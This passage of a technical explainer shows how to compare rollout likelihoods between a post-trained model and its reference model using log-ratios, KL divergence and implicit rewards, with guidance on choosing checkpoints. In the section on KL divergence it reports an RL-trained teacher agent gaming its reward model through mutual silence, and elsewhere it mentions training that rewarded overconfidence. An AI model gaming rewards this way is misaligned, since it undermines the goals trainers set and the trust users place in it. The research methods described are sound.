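# Comparing the likelihood of sampled outputs before and after post-training

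## The models, the outputs and the score

A language model assigns probabilities to text, and training changes them. When a developer further trains a model that has learned to continue documents, so that it can answer questions, hold a conversation or solve mathematics problems, some outputs become more likely and others less likely. Anyone with both versions of the model can compute the probability of the same output under each. The ratio shows how much the training changed the output's probability, and in which direction. Likelihood comparison means computing this ratio for many outputs, sorting them by it and reading those at the top.

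The further training is called post-training. The *base model* is the model before any post-training, and the *post-trained model* is the one whose training is being studied. The *reference model* is the earlier version it is compared with, either the base model or a checkpoint (a saved copy) from partway through post-training. A *rollout* is one complete output sampled from a model in response to a prompt.

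### From the next token to the whole rollout

Language models work on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. Given some text, a model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. These probabilities sum to one and depend on all the earlier tokens, whether they came from the user or the model (*Certain but not Probable?*, 2025). To generate text, a program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the computation until it draws a special token that marks the end.

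The chain rule of probability turns these single steps into a probability for the whole. For a prompt $x$ and a rollout $y$ made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$,

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

The likelihood is conditioned on the prompt tokens but includes no factors for them. With a chat model, the prompt $x$ contains more than the text the user typed. A piece of code called a chat template wraps every message in special tokens that mark whose turn it is (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*), and these tokens are also part of $x$.

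A rollout of 200 tokens whose probabilities have a geometric mean of 0.8 has a probability of about $4 \times 10^{-20}$. Because these products are so small, people usually work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The log-probability of this rollout is about −44.6. Counting how often each model produces the rollout wouldn't work, because nobody will ever sample it twice from either model. Its probability is still easy to compute. One feeds the finished text to the model, which returns the next-token distribution at every position in a single pass, and looks up the probability of each token in the text. Practitioners call this teacher forcing, since the model is given the text instead of generating it. Although sampling is random, the score of a given rollout under a given model is fixed, apart from small numerical differences.

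### What each stage of training optimises

Pretraining, the first stage, adjusts the model's parameters to minimise the negative log-likelihood of a large collection of text, $-\sum_t \log P(x_t \mid x_{<t})$, which means making the actual next token as probable as possible. The resulting model continues documents. Lambert gives the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta. The model names George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and calendar facts about 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained version of the same base model, produces two sentences about Bush and his terms of office and stops.

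Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same loss as pretraining but different data: example answers, which the model learns to imitate token by token. According to Lambert, this stage teaches the model the question-and-answer format and a basic ability to follow instructions.

Preference training uses judgments about which of several answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model, a separate network that predicts such judgments as a score $r(x,y)$. They then adjust the language model so that its own rollouts score highly without drifting too far from the reference model:

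$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right).$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains directly on the preference pairs, without a reward model, and raises the likelihood of the preferred answer relative to that of the rejected one. Both methods reward whole answers rather than the next token.

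Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks whether the answer is right, and training maximises the fraction of rollouts that pass. Developers of reasoning models often left out the KL penalty at this stage, according to Lambert's lecture *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*.

Real recipes combine these in different amounts and orders. OpenAI's 2022 model InstructGPT was trained with SFT on about 10,000 examples, a reward model fitted to about 100,000 comparisons, and RLHF on another 100,000 prompts. Tülu 3 used about a million SFT examples, a million preference pairs, and only about 10,000 prompts for RLVR. The DeepSeek R1 recipe starts with fine-tuning on 100,000 or more reasoning samples, followed by a long run of RLVR, more fine-tuning on filtered outputs, and finally reinforcement learning on both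 kinds of reward. Comparing a post-trained model with its base model can therefore combine the effects of several different training stages.

### The log-ratio

Write $P_{\text{post}}$ for probabilities under the post-trained model and $P_{\text{ref}}$ for those under the reference model. The log-ratio of a rollout is

$$\log P_{\text{post}}(y \mid x) - \log P_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[\log P_{\text{post}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log P_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right].$$

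Each term in square brackets is a *per-token log-ratio*, and the terms add up to the log-ratio of the rollout. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one nat corresponds to a probability ratio of about 2.72. The rollout's log-ratio is positive if training made the rollout more likely and negative if training made it less likely.

Take a rollout of three tokens:

| Token | Probability after training | Probability before | Ratio | Per-token log-ratio (nats) |
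|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.69 |
| Second | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| Third | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 | 1.10 |
| Whole rollout | 0.36 | 0.06 | 6 | 1.79 |

The rollout is six times as likely after training as before. The second token adds nothing to the score, even though it is very probable, because both models give it the same probability (0.8) and the score measures only the change between them. The third token accounts for about 60% of the total. Its value also depends on the first two tokens, because each model calculates the third token's probability given those two, however unlikely the reference model was to produce them.

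Lambert's lecture does this arithmetic in a few lines of code, which sample from the model in training, run the sampled tokens through that model and the reference model, pick out the log-probabilities of those tokens and subtract one sum from the other. People who run reinforcement learning average the result over many rollouts to estimate the KL divergence, and they track the estimate during training. A very large value usually means a bug or a broken model. Likelihood comparison uses the value for each rollout, because a batch average doesn't show which rollouts changed in likelihood.

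### Finding changes that nobody suspected

The method shows which outputs training made more or less likely. Unlike most tests of language models, it doesn't require a guess about what changed. In an ordinary evaluation, someone suspects or hopes for a behaviour, writes prompts that call for it and counts how often it appears. Such evaluations can detect only what they were designed to measure, as Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*. In the example about the president, a test that looked for the name "Bush" would pass both models and miss nearly everything that post-training did.

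Model diffing means comparing two versions of a model directly to find what changed. Kempf and colleagues compared the stable version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a later preview on ordinary user prompts, without targeting any particular behaviour. They found a shift towards structured formatting that Google had not documented. A manual check confirmed that the use of Markdown tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%, a change that a fixed test would have missed unless it counted tables.

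Kempf and colleagues' main methods don't use the two models' probabilities. Instead, they collect responses from both models and have another language model describe the differences, in one method with the help of a tool that extracts interpretable features from the responses. Likelihood comparison needs rollouts from only one model, since the other just scores them, and it gives a number for every rollout and every token. But it doesn't describe the differences, so somebody still has to read the high-scoring text and work out what it has in common. This may be a real weakness. Kempf and colleagues also tried a variant that used KL divergence to find the tokens on which two models disagreed most. It found those tokens, but the differences it surfaced were mostly low-level formatting patterns, and they suspect that token-level methods may have inherent trouble producing abstract descriptions.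 This was a side experiment in an appendix, so it is a reason for caution but doesn't settle the question.

A fixed test is still better for measuring how often a known behavior occurs. A ratio of 6 could mean a rise from 0.06 to 0.36 or from one in a million to six in a million. An open-ended comparison also still depends on its prompts. Kempf and colleagues also ran their methods on a model fine-tuned to assume, without saying so, that its user was a woman. Neither of their two main methods detected the assumption, because the responses to their prompts never stated it.

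### What access the comparison needs

Computing a log-ratio requires log-probabilities from both models for *supplied* text. In practice, this usually means having the weights and running the models oneself. vLLM, a widely used program for running open-weight models, has an option called prompt_logprobs that returns the log-probability of each token in the text one passes in (vLLM forum answer, *What is the purpose of prompt logprobs?*).

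Most commercial services do not score text that the user supplies. According to its reference page, OpenAI's *Create chat completion* returns log-probabilities for the tokens the model generates, with up to 20 alternatives at each position, but has no setting for scoring an existing answer. Rollouts from the post-trained model can therefore come with their own log-probabilities, which supply half of the log-ratio, but the score of those same tokens under the reference model is missing. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) had the same problem with closed models and used a substitute. It asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini whether the context supported a proposed target, and compared the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the first token of the reply. The paper rightly calls this a weaker proxy, since a model's judgment of a text is a different quantity from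 the probability of that text.

Other providers return less. Hsiao (2026) reports in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* that Anthropic's Claude models have never returned log-probabilities, and that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did but 3.1 Pro does not. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), researchers sent a one-token request to every endpoint listed on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many companies. Of the 710 endpoints that responded, 164 (23%) returned log-probabilities. The researchers requested them for a generated token, which is the easier case.

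*Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) mentions repeated sampling as a less efficient fallback for estimating probabilities from closed models. This is workable for a one-word answer, but the 200-token rollout above, with a probability of $4 \times 10^{-20}$, is far too unlikely to estimate this way.

The comparison also requires the weights of the earlier version. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) reports that OLMo 3 Instruct has public checkpoints after SFT, DPO and RLVR, so one can score a rollout before and after each stage. Qwen 3 Instruct, another open-weight model, has no intermediate checkpoints available after SFT, so the effects of its stages can't be separated this way. The earlier version is also not always the base model. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) describes how the SFT stage of OLMo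 3 Instruct starts from the SFT checkpoint of OLMo 3 Think, a sibling reasoning model. Scoring Instruct-SFT against the base model would therefore measure two rounds of fine-tuning rather than one.

### The steps in order

1. Choose the post-trained model, a reference model from its own line of descent, and a set of prompts on which the changes of interest have a chance to show.
2. Sample rollouts, usually from the post-trained model, and keep the exact tokens.
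3. Score every rollout under both models, after the same prompt, and subtract the log-probabilities token by token.
4. Rank the rollouts by log-ratio, with some allowance for length, since a longer rollout adds up more terms.
5. Locate the tokens that contribute most to the high scores, and read them in context.
6. Put the apparent change into words as a hypothesis, and check it on fresh data. The procedure in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) is a good pattern for this: it divides the prompts into two sets, has a language model propose a behavioural difference from paired samples in one set (typically 20 pairs), and runs the statistical test only on the other. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), which compares the internal features of two models and not their output probabilities, likewise treats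 what it finds as a first step that rigorous validation has to follow.

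## What the log-ratio measures

The log-ratio of a rollout can serve as evidence about which model wrote the text, and its average over many rollouts is a distance between the two models. Both interpretations follow from the definitions, so they hold for any two models. Under some assumptions about training, the log-ratio also gives the reward that training maximised, but real training often violates those assumptions.

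A prompt with only three possible answers is enough to show all of this in numbers:

| Answer | Reference probability | Post-trained probability | Ratio | Log-ratio (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.279 | 0.46 | −0.77 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.379 | 1.26 | 0.23 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.343 | 3.43 | 1.23 |

### Evidence about which model wrote the text

Suppose someone sees answer C and has to judge which of the two models wrote it. By Bayes' rule, the odds in favour of the post-trained model are the prior odds times the probability ratio. If both models were equally likely beforehand, the odds become 3.43 to 1, a probability of 77%. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the log-ratio is the amount by which an answer shifts the log-odds, and the log-ratios of independently sampled answers add up.

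No statistic separates the two models better than the log-ratio. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved this in 1933 for any choice between two fully specified distributions, a result called the Neyman-Pearson lemma. A rule for attributing text can raise a false alarm by flagging text from the reference model as post-trained, or it can miss text that the post-trained model wrote. For a given rate of false alarms, the rule that misses the least text flags every rollout whose log-ratio exceeds some threshold $k$.

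The proof is short. Let $\phi^*(y)$ be 1 if the ratio of $y$ exceeds $k$ and 0 otherwise, and let $\phi(y)$ be the probability with which some rival rule flags $y$. Then

$$\sum_y \left[\phi^*(y) - \phi(y)\right]\left[P_{\text{post}}(y \mid x) - k\,P_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right] \ge 0,$$

because the two brackets never have opposite signs. Rearranging, the threshold rule's lead in detections is at least $k$ times its excess in false alarms. A rival with no more false alarms therefore can't have more detections. In the example, flagging only C gives a false-alarm rate of 10% and catches 34% of post-trained answers. Flagging B a third of the time has the same false-alarm rate and catches 13%.

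This is the best argument for sorting rollouts by log-ratio, because sorting puts the text most characteristic of the post-trained model at the top. The lemma covers only how characteristic the text is, and a change in formatting can identify a model as reliably as a change in the advice it gives. The ratio also doesn't reflect how often either model writes the text, so a ranking that should favour common outputs has to weight the ratio, for instance by the output's probability under a mixture of the two models.

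In an extreme case, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025, *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*) trained Pythia-1B, a small open model, on pairs of answers to a graph problem. The preferred answer was a Hamiltonian cycle, a round trip that visits every point of the graph once, and the rejected answer was not. After training, the log-ratio was higher for the correct answer in 99.3% of test pairs, yet the model never generated a correct cycle. Training had multiplied the probability of the correct answers, but they started out so improbable that they were still too unlikely to appear in the model's outputs.

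### Distance between the two models

The KL divergence from the post-trained model to the reference model is, by definition,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{post}} \,\|\, P_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y P_{\text{post}}(y \mid x) \log \frac{P_{\text{post}}(y \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

which is the average log-ratio over rollouts from the post-trained model. If the rollouts come from the reference model instead, the weights in the sum change and the average becomes

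$$\sum_y P_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \log \frac{P_{\text{post}}(y \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = -D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, P_{\text{post}}).$$

In the example, the two averages are 0.30 and −0.27 nats. Their sizes differ because each average gives most weight to the answers its own model is most likely to produce. KL divergence is therefore not strictly a distance, which would be the same in both directions.

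Neither divergence can be negative. Since $\log u \le u - 1$ for every positive $u$, the average of $\log(P_{\text{ref}}/P_{\text{post}})$ over post-trained rollouts is at most the average of $P_{\text{ref}}/P_{\text{post}} - 1$, which is at most zero. So the post-trained model's own rollouts have a positive log-ratio on average, however training changed the model. A positive score on one of these rollouts is therefore unremarkable, and it is more useful to know which rollouts score higher than the rest.

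By the same argument, at most a fraction $e^{-c}$ of post-trained rollouts can have a log-ratio below $-c$, so fewer than 0.7% can fall below −5 nats. If many more do, the sampling settings or the prompt probably differ from the ones used for scoring. By symmetry, fewer than 0.7% of the reference model's rollouts can have a log-ratio above +5 nats.

Nobody can add up the log-ratios of all possible texts, so people average the log-ratios of sampled rollouts instead. This Monte Carlo estimate is right on average but noisy. In the three-answer example, the true divergence is 0.30 nats and the standard deviation of a single sample is 0.79. A single sample gives −0.77 in 28% of cases, even though the divergence can't be negative. Averaging 100 samples reduces the standard deviation of the estimate to 0.08.

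*Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) measured the noise on a real pair of models. The reference was a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on film reviews, and the post-trained model was the same model after DPO training to write positive reviews. The divergence, averaged over 512 prompts, was 6.76 nats. The standard deviation of this average was 0.16 nats with one rollout per prompt and 0.05 with ten. Averaging over 512 independent prompts reduces noise by a factor of about 23, so the typical spread for one rollout on one prompt should be around 3.6 nats.

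At each position of a sampled rollout, both models give probabilities for the whole vocabulary, but the plain estimate uses only those of the sampled token. Amini and colleagues instead average the per-token log-ratio over every token the post-trained model could have drawn there, weighted by that model's probabilities, and add up these averages along the rollout. This is a form of Rao-Blackwellisation. Each average is an exact KL divergence between two next-token distributions, so the estimate is never negative. It is still correct on average, its variance is never higher than the plain estimate's, and its running time is of the same order. In the GPT-2 test, the standard deviation fell from 0.16 to 0.11 nats with one rollout per prompt, and from 0.05 to 0.03 with ten.

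An older fix, which John Schulman proposed in 2020 and many RLHF libraries adopted, did much worse. It adds $P_{\text{ref}}/P_{\text{post}} - 1$ to each log-ratio. The added term averages to zero in theory and makes each sample's estimate non-negative. In the same test, it gave 6.28 nats with a standard deviation of 2.54. A few rollouts, often negative reviews, were far more probable under the reference model than under the post-trained one, which made their added ratios enormous.

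The estimator that averages over the tokens the model might have written is better for measuring how far apart two models are. It can't replace the log-ratio for ranking rollouts, because the average doesn't show whether training made a particular rollout more or less likely.

A small divergence also doesn't mean a small change in behaviour. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) trained an agent to play a teacher in a conversation, and allowed it a total divergence of 10 or 20 nats per episode from the base model, Mixtral. For comparison, making GPT-2's reviews positive took 6.76 nats. The agent learned to exploit the reward model through mutual silence. Nearly all of the divergence came at the start, when the agent had to establish the silence. After that, more silence was likely even under the base model, so the per-token log-ratios stayed small although the conversation was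 nothing like the one the base model would have produced.

### The reward that would explain the change

The RLHF objective, average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, has an exact solution in which the log-ratio appears. The formula predates modern language models, but two papers brought it into this field. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) used it to explain what the penalty does, and *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) turned it into a training method.

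For a single prompt, write the KL term as a sum and collect everything under one logarithm:

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}.$$

The denominator on the right is not yet a probability distribution, because it doesn't sum to one. Dividing it by $Z(x) = \sum_y P_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ makes it one, and the objective becomes $-\beta$ times the KL divergence from $\pi$ to that distribution, plus the constant $\beta \log Z(x)$. A KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when the two distributions are equal. The optimum is therefore

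$$P_{\text{post}}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, P_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Korbak and colleagues read this as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, the exponential of the reward is the evidence, and the post-trained model is the posterior. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{P_{\text{post}}(y \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

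The first term on the right, $\beta$ times the log-ratio, is the *implicit reward*.

The three-answer table comes from this formula, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 for A, B and C, and $\beta = 1$. The unnormalised weights are 0.6, $0.3e \approx 0.815$ and $0.1e^2 \approx 0.739$. Dividing them by their sum, $Z \approx 2.154$, gives the post-trained probabilities. The log-ratios −0.77, 0.23 and 1.23 increase by exactly 1 from each answer to the next, as the rewards do, but each is lower than its reward by $\log Z \approx 0.77$. The probabilities don't determine the rewards' zero point, because adding 10 to all three rewards would multiply every weight by $e^{10}$, and the normalisation would cancel that factor.

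The unknown $\log Z(x)$ is the same for two answers to the same prompt, so it cancels when one answer's implicit reward is subtracted from the other's. DPO relies on this when it fits that difference to people's choices. Rafailov and colleagues treat two reward functions as equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt, since both produce the same preferences and the same optimal model.

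Even in this ideal case, ranking answers by log-ratio across prompts doesn't rank them by reward, because the term that cancels between answers to the same prompt doesn't cancel between prompts. Suppose that every possible answer to a second prompt earns a reward of 2. Training then favours none of them, and all their log-ratios are zero. These answers rank below B on the first prompt, which has a reward of only 1 but a log-ratio of 0.23. The log-ratio reflects how far an answer's reward departs from what the reference model already achieved on that prompt, so a well-rewarded behaviour that the reference model always shows gets a log-ratio near zero.

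The log-ratio determines neither the reward's scale nor its zero point. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) notes that multiplying the reward by a constant has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by it. Someone who doesn't know $\beta$ can therefore recover only the relative sizes of the reward gaps.

### Where real training departs from the derivation

Some papers treat the log-ratio literally as a reward. *Portable Reward Tuning* (2025) describes the log-ratio between a fine-tuned and a pretrained model as an implicit reward that should reflect the preferences of the task. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) applies the same idea to models trained with SFT and with DPO, as if both had learned a reward function contained in their data. The log-ratio shows what trainers rewarded only if training reaches the optimum of a single objective with a KL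 penalty and the model learns only the reward.

Training usually stops before the optimum, which distorts the reward gaps implied by the log-ratio as well as shrinking them. Suppose a toy model has one adjustable logit per answer (the score that the model converts into a probability), and answers A, B and C have reference probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards 0, 1 and 2. The gradient of the average reward with respect to a logit is the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward of 0.5. This is −0.30 for A and 0.15 for both B and C. The KL penalty adds nothing to the first step because the two models start out identical. After one small step, B and C therefore have the same log-ratio, although C's reward is twice B's. The model samples C a third as often as B, so training reinforces it less often. When training stops early, the log-ratio will tend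 to understate the reward of outputs that were rare at the start.

There is evidence that real training runs also stop short of the optimum. Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual algorithm for RLHF, on the task of writing positive film reviews. Both methods have the same optimum, yet DPO reached a higher reward at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO trained on the true reward function. PPO's models therefore can't have been optimal. The experiment used GPT-2-large on a simple task, and later implementations may come closer to the optimum.

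*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues that Korbak's convergence result only suggests what happens in practice, where an explicit penalty often has much the same effect as stopping training once the divergence reaches a threshold. The effective $\beta$ then depends on when training stopped. According to Lambert, $\beta$ wasn't constant in the first RLHF work on language models, because a controller raised and lowered it during training to hold the divergence near a target.

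Post-training in several stages with different objectives causes another problem, because the log-ratio between the final model and the base model is the sum of the log-ratios of all the stages, and often only one of them had a KL-penalised reward. For example, Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, computed implicit rewards from Llama-2-chat and its base model, which differ by both SFT and RLHF.

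Lambert shows that minimising the SFT loss amounts to minimising the KL divergence from the distribution of the example answers to the model. If SFT matched that distribution exactly, the SFT part of such a sum would be the logarithm of how many times more often an answer occurs among the examples than in the base model's output. If 90% of the example answers open with a greeting and 1% of the base model's do, the greeting gets a log-ratio of 4.5 nats, even though nobody judged answers with a greeting to be better than those without.

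Without a KL penalty there is no $\beta$, so the formula does not apply. Korbak and colleagues point out that a model that maximizes reward alone writes only the highest-scoring text. In the example, such a model always answers C. The log-ratio of C is then 2.30 nats, the negative logarithm of its reference probability, and the log-ratios of A and B are both minus infinity, although their rewards differ. If a program passes both B and C, every split of probability between them earns the same expected reward, so their log-ratios depend on the path that training took.

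This case is common. Lambert reports that the recipes for GLM-5 and for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and K3, all open-weight models, have no KL penalty. His team tried a small one for TMax, an agent that works in a computer terminal, and found that it made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe set $\beta$ to zero. The practice isn't universal, and *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) warns that without any constraint, optimisation often ends in incoherent output. Lambert adds that reinforcement learning on a model's own samples tends to find solutions close to the starting model even without a penalty. That keeps log-ratios moderate but doesn't make them proportional to the reward.

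Even with one stage and a penalty, a model learns from finite data, and the update also changes the likelihood of text that no reward or preference covered. Razin and colleagues wrote four answers that agree with a statement and four that disagree, then trained four small models (1 to 1.5 billion parameters) with the DPO loss to prefer agreement. The implicit reward ranked every pair of original answers correctly, but it was right on only about 2% of paraphrased pairs. Guessing would give 50%, so training had shifted the likelihoods of the paraphrases in favor of disagreement. Separate reward models, trained on the same data but scoring the network's internal representation of the answer, ranked every paraphrased pair correctly.

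They attribute this to competition between tokens, since raising the probability of one word lowers the probability of others that would fit in the same place, including its synonyms. The effect is most extreme with only eight training answers, but a weaker version appeared in six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters trained on UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset. Their implicit rewards generalised worse than separate reward models to paraphrased and translated answers, but about as well or better to mathematics and code. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) had earlier found that DPO's implicit reward was consistently less accurate than a separate reward model. These tests scored answers that the researchers supplied, so the effect may be weaker on rollouts that the post-trained model writes itself. Still, a negative log-ratio on a sentence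 doesn't show that the trainers penalised its meaning.

If every assumption held, the log-ratio would reveal the reward that training used, which may not be the one the trainers intended. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on a reward model's score minus a length penalty, and this combined reward favoured overconfidence, which nobody wanted. The answers became shorter, as intended, but also more confident in tone and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Without the length penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels.

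### Every pair of models has an implicit reward

A defender of the reward reading can answer all of these objections at once by defining the reward, for any two models, however they were made, as $r(x,y) = \beta \log \left(P_{\text{post}}(y \mid x)/P_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right)$. Then $Z(x) = \sum_y P_{\text{post}}(y \mid x) = 1$, and the post-trained model is exactly the optimum for that reward. This requires only shared support, meaning that each model gives some probability to everything the other can write. Language models with the same vocabulary normally meet this condition because they give every token a probability above zero. Mitchell and colleagues make this argument and say that their framework applies to any fine-tuned model, whether or not reinforcement learning produced it.

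The argument is correct, but it holds for every pair of models, so it can't be used to determine how a particular pair came about. If someone added random noise to a model's weights, the damaged model would still be the exact optimum for some reward, even though nothing was rewarded. Every positive value of $\beta$ also gives a reward that fits. An implicit reward defined this way is just another name for the log-ratio. It completely describes how the output probabilities changed, but it doesn't prove what the trainers rewarded.

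The log-ratio can be very useful as a description of how fine-tuning changes a model's probabilities. Mitchell and colleagues took the log-ratio between a small fine-tuned model and its small base model, and added it, token by token, to the log-probabilities of a much larger base model. This required only the change in probabilities, not an account of the rewards behind it. One example asks where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small base model gives high probability to his year of birth as well as to places, while the small fine-tuned model favours places but doesn't identify the right one. Adding their log-ratio raises the probability of places relative to years, and the large base model supplies the correct city. Averaged over three model families and two sets of questions, with GPT-4 as the judge, this combination achieved nearly 70% of the gain in factual accuracy that the large fine-tuned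 model had over the small fine-tuned model. The families included Vicuna, trained by SFT alone, and Llama-2-chat, trained with SFT and RLHF.

Inferring rewards from the log-ratio requires evidence from outside the two models. Developers who still have the reward model can use it to score several answers to each prompt, then plot the scores against the log-ratios. If training reached the optimum, the points for each prompt lie on a straight line with slope $\beta$. The farther the points are from that line, the less accurately the log-ratio reflects the reward. Outsiders rarely have the reward model. For them, a high log-ratio on flattering answers supports the claim that training made those answers more likely, but it remains a hypothesis that somebody rewarded flattery.

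## Choosing the reference model, the prompts and the source of the rollouts

The same rollout can score 14 nats or 2, depending on which earlier version serves as the reference. Suppose a model went through SFT and then preference training. For any rollout,

$$\log \frac{P_{\text{final}}}{P_{\text{base}}} = \log \frac{P_{\text{final}}}{P_{\text{SFT}}} + \log \frac{P_{\text{SFT}}}{P_{\text{base}}},$$

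because the SFT model's probability cancels. If the total is 14 nats and SFT accounts for 12 of them, preference training contributed only 2. It made the rollout about 7 times as likely, whereas SFT had made it about 160,000 times as likely. Anyone who sorted rollouts by the total would mostly be reading the effects of SFT. A study of preference training therefore needs the checkpoint from just before preference training began.

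The equation also holds for single tokens. Over rollouts from the final model, the first term on the right averages to the KL divergence from the final model to the SFT model. The second term doesn't average to the divergence between the SFT and base models, because the rollouts weren't sampled from the SFT model. Its average can even be negative if preference training raised the probability of text that SFT had made less likely.

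SFT often accounts for most of the measured change in behaviour during post-training. In *Coopshift*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) had copies of a model play cooperation games against each other, and tested seven model families before post-training, after SFT and after preference or reward training. Showing the players forty past rounds instead of two lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point in the base models, 8 after SFT and 11 after preference or reward training. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), OLMo 2 7B failed 194 of 400 recall tests as a base model, 58 after SFT, 49 after DPO and 48 after RLVR.

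The split between stages varies, though, even within a model family. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured how much each stage narrowed the range of stories that OLMo 2 models write. In the 7B model, SFT reduced the measure by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. In the 13B model, SFT reduced it by 14.9% and DPO by 25.6%.

Even with the right checkpoint, the log-ratio measures only what a stage did to one starting model. The same preference data might have changed a different SFT model in other ways. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) points out that a single sequence of stages can't separate the effect of the current stage from effects inherited from earlier ones. Its experiments therefore compare five sequences, including DPO before reinforcement learning and the reverse.

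### Finding the right checkpoint

Several developers publish their models after each stage:

| Model | Released versions, in training order |
|---|---|
| OLMo 2 (7B, 13B and 32B) | base, SFT, DPO, RLVR |
| OLMo 3 Think | base, SFT, DPO, RLVR |
| OLMo 3 RL-Zero | base, RLVR |
| Tülu 3 | Llama 3.1 base, SFT, DPO, RLVR |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | base, SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO, final alignment stage |
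| Instella-MoE | base, SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning |
| Zephyr 7B | Mistral 7B base, SFT, DPO |

The Allen Institute for AI publishes the OLMo models and their training data. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes the older release, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the newer one. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists the Apertus checkpoints, and the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) lists the Instella checkpoints. RL-Zero is the simplest case for studying RLVR because its RL training starts directly from the base model, without SFT. There are RL-Zero versions for mathematics, code, instruction following, general chat and a mixture of these.

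The reference needs to be a model that the post-trained model was trained from, not just one with the same ancestor. Tülu 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 instruct model both descend from the Llama 3.1 base, as *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) notes, so their log-ratio compares two training recipes. A model labeled "base" may also have been trained on instruction data. Ettinger and colleagues put such data, along with reasoning traces, into a late phase of OLMo 3's pretraining, which they call midtraining. A habit that the model picked up there gets a low log-ratio against the finished base model, so detecting it would require a checkpoint from before midtraining, which they also released.

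Without the intermediate checkpoint, only the total change is available. A total of 14 nats might be 12 from one stage and 2 from the next, or the reverse, and a total near zero might combine a gain of 5 nats in one stage with an equal loss in another. One can't infer the split from how such stages usually work. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) followed habits that Tülu 3 models had learned in SFT through the later stages. Some became stronger and others weaker, and the researchers found no simple rule that predicted which. The total therefore supports claims about post-training as a whole, but not about preference training.

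Another descendant of the same base model can hint at which stage caused a shift. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared Llama 2 with two descendants, Llama-2-Chat (SFT and RLHF) and Vicuna (SFT only). In both cases, the base model ranked only about 5–7% of the output tokens below third place, and many of the same words recurred among those tokens. So SFT alone can cause shifts of this kind, although the comparison doesn't show how much of Llama-2-Chat's shift came from its own SFT stage. Where the data and code are public, researchers can also rerun a stage, as *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) did with OLMo 2's post-training scripts. Qwen 3 32B has no public base model, so researchers can't measure even the total shift from its post-training.

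### The chat template

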